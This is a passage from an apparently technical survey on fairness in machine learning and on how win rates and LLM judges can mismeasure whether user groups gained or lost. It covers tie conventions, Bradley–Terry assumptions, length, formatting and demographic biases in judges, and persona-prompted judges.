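Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down more broadly. They include cases where the worse-off group gains, if the other group's loss was not needed for that gain. Suppose a screening program catches 80% of future lung cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The clinic lowers the threshold for Black patients until the program catches 70%, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. It could then close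 the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the program catches 70% of their cancers too. The program would then miss ten more of every hundred cancers in white patients, without helping any Black patient.

Fairness methods tend to change predictions in both groups because this closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Both groups have some predictions that the model is unsure about, and changing those reduces accuracy only slightly. If a method changes only the disadvantaged group's predictions, it has to alter some that the model was more confident about.

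Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 70%, the clinic would stop after the first step. In a demonstration on income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions as far as a standard equality method had, left men's rate unchanged, and lost less accuracy than that method.

If the clinic can offer only a fixed number of scans, giving one group more means giving the other fewer. A higher detection rate also brings more false alarms, so the change is a Pareto improvement only if patients judge the extra detections to be worth the extra false alarms.

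### A levelled-down model is easy to beat

A model that has got worse for every group is a very easy baseline to beat. In the face test, the original network had accuracies of 93.85% and 91.44% for the two groups, and with FairMixup these fell to 90.42% and 86.36%. A new fairness method that reached 92% and 89% could truthfully be reported as a Pareto improvement over FairMixup, but going back to the original network would raise accuracy more for both groups.

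The claim would matter only if somebody were actually using the levelled-down model, because repairing it would then bring people a real benefit.

### Choosing the fairest model on the frontier

The gap penalties that Tanji and colleagues tested on employment data produced models that others dominated. Their alternative, BADR, considers only models on the Pareto frontier and looks for the one that does best on a fairness measure of the developer's choice:

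$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{Unfairness}(w_\lambda), \qquad w_\lambda = \arg\min_w \sum_g \lambda_g F_g(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $F_g$ is group $g$'s average loss on the training data, and the weights $\lambda_g$ add up to one. In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight.
2. Train the model to minimise the weighted average of the groups' losses.
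3. Measure the unfairness of the resulting model.
4. Adjust the weights in the direction that reduces unfairness, and return to step 2.

The fairness measure can affect the model only through the weights, so it can't cause needless damage. If the loss in the opening example is the error rate, the original model's errors of 10% and 20% give a weighted average of at most 20%, whatever the weights. The levelled-down model's average is always 21%, so step 2 would never choose it.

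Tanji and colleagues can guarantee this only for training losses and for certain simple models, such as regularised logistic regression, not for deep networks. BADR can also make some groups worse off. Ordinary training is the special case in which each group's weight is its share of the data, so its result is already on the frontier. If BADR picks a different model, at least one group's training loss must be higher than under ordinary training.

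In tests on 102 samples of census data, BADR had an average unfairness score of 0.295, against 0.318 to 0.347 for four other methods that also aim for the frontier. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 75.9% to 76.4% for the others. On four datasets with numerical outcomes, it reduced unfairness to 0.867, compared with 1.024 for the best competing method. BADR therefore seems to find fairer models with little loss of average accuracy, though this comparison does not include results for each group.

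Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, use the term in its other sense, for the frontier between overall loss and unfairness. A model that is 79% accurate on both groups can be on that frontier if no other model without a gap is more accurate.

### When people accept a loss for equality

Some researchers defend equal error rates even when achieving them makes some groups worse off. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote as opponents, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need more prediction errors than others. On this view, errors are a burden, and putting more of them on one group is unjust even if equalizing them helps nobody directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that a missed cancer harms the patient no matter how many cancers the program misses in other groups.

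A temporary loss can also pressure people with the power to change things. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly make a model worse for a company's main customers until the company fixes it for everyone. But levelling down can also protect an injustice, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

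In competitive settings, accuracy may be the wrong measure of how well a group does. If two groups compete for the same jobs, removing an unfair advantage from one can help the other, even if the model's accuracy for the second group stays the same. A change that looks like levelling down in the accuracy figures may therefore transfer opportunities from one group to the other.

Researchers who report that A lost 11 points and B lost one, and argue that equality justifies those losses, are making a value judgement that better measurement could not refute. They would be factually wrong to say that no group lost or that B's accuracy improved. Even a commitment to equality would not justify B's lost point if the developer could have reached 80 for both groups, which is just as equal and better for both.

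## What win rates measure and what they miss

In the tests on faces, accuracy figures showed how much each group lost. Such figures are seldom available for written answers, so papers on language models often report each group's win rate instead. A win rate combines many verdicts into one number, which can be above 50% even for a group that the change made worse off.

### Three ways to count a tie

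Suppose a judge compares a new system's answers with the old system's on 100 prompts from one group. The new system wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Researchers turn these counts ($W$, $L$ and $T$) into a win rate in three ways.

| Treatment of ties | Formula | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $W/(W+L)$ | 60% |
| Half a win for each side | $(W+T/2)/(W+L+T)$ | 55% |
| A win for neither side | $W/(W+L+T)$ | 30% |

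Researchers currently use all three ways of handling ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) leaves ties out of its main analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a win. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI agents on research tasks, counts a tie as a win for neither agent.

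Leaving ties out and splitting them always give the same leader. If $t$ is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, then

$$\frac{W+T/2}{W+L+T} - \frac12 = (1-t)\left(\frac{W}{W+L} - \frac12\right).$$

In the example, the new system wins 30% of comparisons, the old system wins 20%, and the rest are ties. The new system's win rate is 60% if ties are dropped and 55% if each counts as half a win. If ties stay in the total but count for neither side, its win rate is 30%, which looks like a defeat even though it won more often than the old system. Under that rule, 50% no longer means that the systems are level. The earlier table for MaxMin-RLHF put Tulu2-7B at 50% against itself, which is correct only if ties are dropped or count as half.

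The convention for ties can also change which group seems to have gained more. Suppose a second group has 48 wins, 42 losses and 10 ties. Its win rate is 53%, lower than the first group's, if ties are dropped or count as half a win. If ties stay in the total but count for neither side, its win rate is 48%, above the first group's 30%.

A recorded tie does not always mean that two answers were judged equally good. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, records a tie when its software cannot read a verdict after a second attempt. *CoArena* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, counts "both unacceptable" as a tie. A group that both systems fail can therefore have the same 50% win rate as a group that both serve well.

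Many researchers ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order can affect the verdict. They then have to decide how to count the cases where the verdict flips. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research ideas from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 won 90 cases in both orders and lost 38 in both, and the other 72 depended on the order. Its win rate is 70% if those 72 cases are excluded, 63% if each counts as half a win, and 45% if they stay in the total but count as wins for neither model.

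Counting a win only when the judge picks the same winner in both presentation orders can remove most of the data. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) examined this rule with models that judge edited images. One model reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the image order was swapped, compared with 10.5% when the order stayed the same. If a judge reverses its verdicts more often for one group, perhaps because it handles that group's language poorly, that group's win rate will be based on fewer comparisons, and probably on the easier ones.

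### What a tie can hide

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites, 30–40% of which were draws. In a sample of 3,000, draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made little difference to the likelihood of a draw.

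Lee found that closely matched models did tie more often. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, but 21.1% among pairs that split those votes almost evenly. The studies may disagree because Lee measured closeness by the votes between the two models, while Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating.

If easy questions produce more ties, the kind of question a group asks affects its win rate. Suppose one group mostly asks for simple facts and another mostly asks for stories. When each tie counts as half a win, the first group's win rate will be closer to 50%, even if the new system wins the same share of comparisons that aren't ties in both groups.

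A tie can also hide a loss. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out part of the supporting reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The researchers then gave LLM judges stricter instructions, meant to stop them from favouring answers that display citations. Under some of these instructions, judges declared ties where they had previously preferred the complete answer, although they still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. If a new system started leaving out supporting reasoning for one group, a judge with these instructions could record ties even though that group's answers had become worse.

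Less obvious changes to the instructions can have a similar effect. When Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked a judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Papers should therefore publish wins, losses and ties separately for each group, so that readers can apply whichever convention they prefer. Medical statisticians already separate the three outcomes. *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) describes how they compare every treated patient with every untreated one, estimate the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, and only then calculate summary measures.

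### Small wins and large losses

A win rate ignores how much better or worse each answer is, which is one reason why win rates and mean scores disagreed in the SharedRep-RLHF results. Suppose a group gains 1 point on each of 60 prompts and loses 3 points on each of the other 40. Its win rate is 60%, but its mean change is

$$\frac{60 \times 1 - 40 \times 3}{100} = -0.6.$$

If the points measure what the group cares about, the group is worse off.

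Win rates and mean scores conflict in other papers too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a version of the language model Qwen3-8B whose mean rating on 80 questions was 7.97 out of 10, slightly above the starting model's 7.94, but its win rate against the starting model was only 47.94%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The judging method may also have contributed, because the judge rated answers one at a time for the mean but compared them side by side for the win rate.

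One remedy is to give strong preferences more weight. As Yorke explains, Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one. If a group slightly prefers the new system on 60 prompts and strongly prefers the old one on 40, the new system gets 60 wins out of 180, or 33%. Yorke's own score spaces the five verdicts equally, which gives the new system 45 on a scale where 50 is a tie. Both methods show the new system losing, but their weights are guesses about how much worse a strong loss is than a slight one. If a strong preference counted as less than 1.5 wins, the new system would come out ahead.

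An overall win rate can also stay level while one group's rises and another's falls, because the gains and losses cancel. Similar cancelling happened across prompts when Yorke ran the same judge again on the same answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

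### Win rates against a third system

Papers often compare both the old and the new system with a third one, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with Tulu2-7B. The two win rates do not settle which system a group prefers. Suppose a group uses a system equally often for three tasks and would give the answers these scores:

| Task | Old system | New system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 7 | 6 | 5 |
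| Summaries | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Advice | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The old system beats the third system on one of the three tasks and the new system beats it on two, so the group's win rate seems to double from 33% to 67%. But the group prefers the old system to the new one on two of the tasks, explanations and advice. If the developer switches systems, this group gets an answer it likes less two thirds of the time.

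If the Bradley–Terry model held, researchers could calculate the win rate for the direct comparison by multiplying the odds from the other two. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. For the table above, the same method predicts that the new system beats the old one 80% of the time, but the true figure is 33%.

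For the minority in P1, MaxMin-RLHF had a win rate of 60.00% against Tulu2-7B, and the single-reward model trained on the 10:1 mix had 45.08%. If Bradley–Terry held, the minority would prefer MaxMin-RLHF to the single-reward model in about 65% of direct comparisons. That is plausible, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

The group in the table has consistent preferences on every task, and the cycle appears only when the tasks are combined. LLM judges can also be non-transitive on a single prompt, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by win rate against one fixed opponent. They had two OpenAI models judge four sets of three systems. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three systems were about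 equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was non-transitive on 21% to 23%.

The judges' preferences were non-transitive partly because they depended on the order of the answers. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even on prompts where swapping the answers did not change them. Allowing the judge to declare ties made the problem worse.

Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 models, using each in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. They found no complete cycles after averaging over all prompts, and some of the inconsistencies were small. For example, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should have had the same win rate, but it had 72%. Differences of a few points can reorder models of similar quality, and many reported gains for groups are no larger.

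They propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and use a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each one's strength from the results. After an adjustment for answer length, which can sway a judge, the tournament's ranking was closer to the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, with Spearman's correlation rising from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's from 82.1% to 86.3%. A variant called SWIM, which matches each model mainly against others of similar strength, does almost as well and needs about 5 matches instead of 19 to place a model on a leaderboard of 20.

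A tournament is useful for ranking many systems, but it can't replace a direct comparison between an old system and a new one. In the example with three tasks, each system wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds of its comparisons with the other. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength, although the group prefers the old system to the new one.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, using either win rate against a fixed opponent or mean score, and ran each judge ten times. The expected ordering held with every judge in eight pairs. In three pairs the judges disagreed with one another, in two the result changed when the same judge ran again, and in two every judge contradicted the expected ordering.

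### Equal win rates, unequal benefits

Win rates are even harder to compare between groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same preference data and compared each with its own starting version. The table shows two of these models, with ratings out of 10 from one judge on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Mean rating | Gain | Win rate against starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
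| Pythia-410M | 2.56 → 2.81 | 0.25 | 75.25% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.94 → 4.60 | 0.66 | 70.53% |

Pythia-410M has the higher win rate, but its mean gain is less than half as large. If the rows were two groups of users, the first group would seem to have benefited more, judging by win rate. A developer who used win rate to decide which group was worse off would help the second group, even though the first group's answers still rate only 2.81.

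Reports of gains also mix percentage points with relative change. Rises from 20% to 30% and from 50% to 60% are both ten points, but the relative gains are 50% and 20%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that their method of selecting training data improved Llama-3.1-8B's win rate by an average of 11.42% over four benchmarks. This is a relative gain, equivalent to an average of 8.8 percentage points. Relative figures also depend on whether the author counts wins or losses. If a win rate goes from 90% to 95%, wins rise by about 6% and losses fall by half. Papers should report the starting and final win rates for each group so that readers can work out either figure.

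A group near the ceiling can barely show a gain. If the old system already beats a third system on 96% of a group's prompts, the new system can add at most four points. Comparing the old and new systems directly also has a ceiling. Suppose the old system answers 90 of a group's 100 prompts perfectly. The new system can only tie or lose on those 90. With ties counted as half, its win rate is 55% if it ties on all of them and wins the other ten, but it could also lose on all 100. If a paper reports no gain for such a group, the reason may be a limit of the measure.

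Win rates near 0% are a bigger problem than win rates near 100% for a claim that no group lost, because they have little room to fall. If the old system beats a very strong opponent on only 3% of a group's prompts, that group's win rate can fall by at most three percentage points, however bad the new answers are. Comparing the new system directly with the old one avoids this, because two equally good systems would each have a win rate of 50%, which can fall much further.

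### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support without further assumptions. They set two conditions for evaluating a model against a chosen opponent:

- With one prompt and one possible answer from each system, the result must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer.
- With many prompts and answers, the result must weight each case by how often it occurs.

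They prove that only one kind of formula meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the opponent's answer, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Ordinary win rate is the case $h(p) = p$. Roughly, the weighting condition breaks any evaluation down into single cases, and the other condition determines what each case can contribute.

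This is a strong argument against some common alternatives. For example, developers sometimes test whether a model ranks pairs of existing answers correctly, but the model might rarely write answers like those. Average reward is equivalent to a win rate with $h$ as the log-odds, but only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. So a reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is than another depends on that assumption as well as on the recorded choices.

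The theorem allows any increasing $h$, so it doesn't settle whether a group gained, because the answer can depend on which $h$ is used. Suppose people in a group prefer the new system's answer with probability 0.6 on 90 prompts and 0.01 on the other 10. The new system looks better than the old one by its ordinary win rate, which is 54%, but worse by its average log-odds of winning, which are −0.09. Zhang and Ranganath show that if Bradley–Terry holds, the same model is best for every $h$ and every opponent. But the pooled preferences of groups that disagree generally do not fit Bradley–Terry.

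Weighting cases by how often they occur also gives a small group little influence on the overall win rate, as it does with overall accuracy. Researchers therefore need a separate win rate for each group. Even then, the theorem provides no way to compare a win for one group with a win for another, because the data record only which answer each person preferred.

Zhang and Ranganath's argument applies only to preference data. Researchers who also have ratings, counts of factual errors, or records of whether users finished their tasks can use this other data to measure the size of a gain or loss.

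### Comparing new with old inside each group

The best evidence that nobody lost comes from comparing the new system directly with the old one within each group, on prompts typical of that group, and measuring how large any losses are. The results below are invented and cover two groups with 100 prompts each.

| Group | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties as half | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
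| A | 30, by 1 point each | 20, by 3 points each | 50 | 55% | −0.30 |
| B | 45, by 2 points each | 15, by 1 point each | 40 | 65% | +0.75 |

Both win rates are above 50%, so a paper that reported only win rates could claim a Pareto improvement. But the mean changes show that group A did worse on average. Group B also got worse answers on 15 prompts, which would refute the much stronger claim that no answer got worse, but not a claim about the group's average outcome.

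Researchers should still report the worst losses in both groups, because a few answers can be dangerous even when the average is good. If group B's 15 losses included wrong advice about medicines, that advice could harm people despite a mean gain of 0.75.

Measuring the size of a loss usually requires scores, which can miss small differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge. When it scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores, and about two thirds of pairs tied. When it directly compared the answers in 7,000 pairs, it almost always preferred one. Researchers can use direct comparisons to find which answer is better and scores to estimate by how much.

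They also need to set a non-inferiority margin for the mean loss before they see the results.

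## How the judge can create or hide a group's gain

A win rate counts the judge's choices, and the judge is often not a member of the group. If the judge's errors favour the new system, a group's measured win rate can rise even though its members like the new answers less. Errors that favour the opponent can hide a real gain.

### From the true win rate to the observed one

Let $w$ be a system's true win rate for a group, meaning the share of comparisons in which the group's members prefer its answer to the opponent's. (Ties are left out here.) When members prefer the system's answer, the judge agrees with them at rate $s$. When they prefer the opponent's answer, it agrees at rate $c$. The judge therefore credits the system with a share $s$ of its true wins and, wrongly, with a share $1-c$ of its true losses:

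$$\text{observed} = s\,w + (1-c)(1-w).$$

The formula comes from medical screening, where $s$ is the test's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that it applies to win rates as well as accuracy.

Suppose an old system has a true win rate of 50% against a fixed opponent, and the judge agrees with the group 85% of the time whichever answer the group prefers. A new system writes longer answers, which the group likes slightly less but the judge favours. The judge now recognises 95% of the new system's true wins but only 70% of its true losses. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a new system whose answers are shorter and better.

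| System | True win rate | $s$ | $c$ | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |
| New, longer answers | 45% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 59% |
| New, shorter answers | 55% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 41% |

Longer answers raise the measured change by 14 points, so a loss of five points looks like a gain of nine. Shorter answers lower it by the same amount, which is enough to make a gain of five look like a loss of nine.

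These reversals happen because the judge's error rates differ between the systems. If $s$ and $c$ are the same for both systems, the observed change is the true change multiplied by Youden's index, $J = s + c - 1$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to what the group prefers. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, the observed change has the right direction but is smaller than the true change. At $s = c = 0.85$, a five-point loss appears as 3.5 points. At $s = c = 0.60$, it appears as one point, which many researchers would accept as no loss.

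A judge's bias is especially misleading when it affects all groups alike. If the new system writes longer answers for everyone, a judge that favours length may raise every group's win rate, and the result will look like a Pareto improvement.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, though the judges were marking answers right or wrong instead of choosing between them. On biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 12.7 points behind according to one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points behind according to another's. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have thought the wrong ranking was well established. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers ($J$ of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's ($J$ of 0.38 and 0.53).

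### Length, formatting and order

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. To test for length bias, for example, they had a language model rewrite each pair to make the worse answer longer and the better one shorter. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. To test for order bias, they only moved the worse answer into first place, and to test for racial bias, they added a statement of the writer's race to the better answer. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

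| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Order (%) | Stated race (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 21.7 |

Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times, but it also went from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figures were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The race results may also partly reflect something other than bias, because an irrelevant opening sentence can make an answer seem worse whatever it mentions. Even so, the seven reward models in the study changed 18% to 55% of their correct choices after a statement of race, and developers use such models to train other systems.

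None of these judges is a current leading model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on pairs of answers that had the same content but differed in one feature. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the answer with that feature minus the share for the other answer, so an unbiased judge scores zero.

| Judge | Markdown formatting | Greater length |
|---|---|---|
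| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Every judge except GPT-4o chose the version with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) 73% to 97% of the time, while two people judging 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny, but the difference is large. Length bias varied by judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

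Soumik found almost no bias towards the answer shown first, with scores of 0.04 or less, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a lot in some judges. The choice of judges explains part of the difference. The tests also differed. Soumik gave each judge two identical answers, which are easy to rate as a tie, so a judge may pass that test even if order affects its verdict when the answers differ.

Length bias can affect groups in opposite ways. In the P2 pair of groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, one group wanted short answers and the other wanted full background. If a new system wrote longer answers for everyone, a judge that favors longer answers would exaggerate the second group's gain and hide the first group's loss.

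### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also favor its own answers, or those of related models. A high win rate for its own answers doesn't prove this, because those answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the answer's quality can't explain the difference.

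Hard questions also make self-preference difficult to measure, because an uncertain judge will sometimes choose wrong answers whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from another model of similar ability. If those rates were 40% and 35%, only the extra five percentage points would count as self-preference.

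Soumik found that judges did not consistently favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B was one of the judges that underrated Gemma 3 12B, an older model from the same family.

### Judges told to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting people from every group is expensive, so some researchers give an LLM judge a demographic profile and ask it to answer as a person with that profile would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether this brings the judge's answers closer to the group's.

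The researchers used 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 12 had further training to follow instructions, as most judges have. The models rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of Twitter posts and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, each on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

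Members of a group disagree with one another, so the study compares the whole spread of ratings. Its distance measure, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If $p_j$ is the probability the judge gives to point $j$ on the scale, and $q_j$ is the share of the group that chose it, then

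$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|.$$

Closeness is 1 when the judge's ratings match the group's perfectly and 0 when all the judge's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other. In one example, four men and four women rated the same Reddit comment. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. Two women chose the first point, one chose the third, and one chose the fifth. Both groups have the same average rating, but the closeness between them is only 0.75, so a judge that matched the average could still misrepresent either group.

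Without a profile, most judges were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap in closeness between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the judge's probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to annotators with a college degree. Gender made almost no difference.

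On average, adding a profile had almost no effect on instruction-tuned judges. It brought five of the 12 closer to the groups named in the profiles, moved five further away and left two unchanged. But the direction of the effect depended on the group. Judges moved slightly closer to White annotators and to men when given those profiles, and further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women, whom they represented better without a profile. The largest loss for any single characteristic was 0.033, for Black annotators. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

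The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes. The table compares how far a group's average rating differed from the overall average with how far the profile shifted the instruction-tuned judges' ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
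| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

On the politeness task, the shift was in the wrong direction for Asian annotators, but the models' ratings didn't move further from those of any minority group. Without a profile, the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, against 0.58), so almost any increase brought their ratings closer to people's. A profile can therefore make a judge more accurate for a group without giving it any true information about that group.

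For base models, adding a profile brought the judge closer to every group, a Pareto improvement in closeness. But the average gain was only 0.014, and without a profile, base models were 0.077 behind instruction-tuned ones. A researcher would do better to use an instruction-tuned judge with no profile.

The study covers three English tasks, with about six ratings per text, so the estimates for small groups are rough. It tests ratings of single texts, not choices between two answers. Larger models' ratings were closer to those of people in general, but a profile did not help larger models more than smaller ones, which is some reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem.

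### Predicting a person's choice from a profile

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave an LLM judge a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source of the choices | GPT-4's agreement with the person (%) |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts and their authors' traits | 94.6 |
| Conversations with language models, users from 75 countries | 72.8 |
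| US opinion surveys | 63.5 |
| Reactions to distressing news articles | 59.1 |

The Reddit task is easy because one answer openly reflects something in the description. The conversation task is closest to what a developer wants to know. At 72.8% agreement, if the judge errs equally often in both directions, $J$ is about 0.46, and a true ten-point loss for a group would appear as a loss of less than five points. At the survey task's accuracy, it would appear as about 2.7 points.

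A better judge might not help much, because the descriptions, which give details like a person's age, income and party, may contain too little information to reveal most of their opinions. Dong and colleagues also showed the descriptions to crowd workers for 300 survey questions and took the majority vote of three workers on each. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time.

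Dong and colleagues suggest having the judge rate its certainty and keeping only the confident verdicts. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right about 90% of the time on the conversations and 80% on the surveys. But only 12% of the conversations and 16% of the survey questions met that threshold. A group's win rate would then cover only the few cases in which its members' choices are easiest to predict, and the filter would probably exclude members with unusual tastes first.

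### When one model sets the target and grades the result

In some experiments, a single language model simulates a group's preferences, supplies the training signal and grades the trained system, as GPT-4 did in the main MaxMin-RLHF experiment. Training then moves the system towards the simulated preferences, and the test measures how closely it matches them. The measured gain can therefore be large even if the simulated preferences differ from the group's real ones.

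Suppose a model simulates older users as wanting short, simple answers, when 70% prefer the old system's fuller answers and 30% prefer the new short ones. Training makes every answer short, and the same model, acting as judge, chooses the new answer 90% of the time regardless of what a real user would have preferred. Then $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, so $J$ is zero. The observed win rate is 90%, but the true one is 30%. Testing on fresh prompts would not reveal the error, because the judge would still be wrong about what older users want.

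Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Models trained on similar text may share a stereotype. A judge may also favour systems related to it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites evidence of "preference leakage", in which judges favour models whose training data came from models similar to the judge.

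Circular experiments can still show whether a training method can satisfy several conflicting targets at once, if the simulated preferences are precisely defined. This is useful when developing a method, and a method that fails this test is unlikely to work for real groups. But even a successful experiment does not measure whether any real group gained or lost.

One test in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) is partly circular. The paper's training method, P-GRPO, compares the reward for each answer with the usual reward for that user's preference cluster, so that users who are hard to please do not weaken the training signal. For one dataset, the language model Qwen3-32B wrote music reviews in the voices of seven invented people, such as a 65-year-old urban planner who loves jazz. Training rewarded overlap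 with these reviews, and the test also measured overlap. On one overlap measure, P-GRPO scored 0.627, compared with 0.608 for the standard method. This shows that P-GRPO imitates Qwen's seven characters slightly better, but not whether real people with similar tastes would notice a difference.

### A second judge and other prompts

Wang and colleagues also used two datasets of real texts, KGRec for music and Goodreads for books, and a judge that had not written the targets. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred P-GRPO to the standard method in every preference cluster on both datasets. They then checked the overall result with a second judge and three versions of the instructions. The table gives P-GRPO's win rate.

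| Dataset and prompt | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B (%) | Judged by Gemma-2-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KGRec, minimal prompt | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| KGRec, structured prompt | 54.6 | 55.4 |
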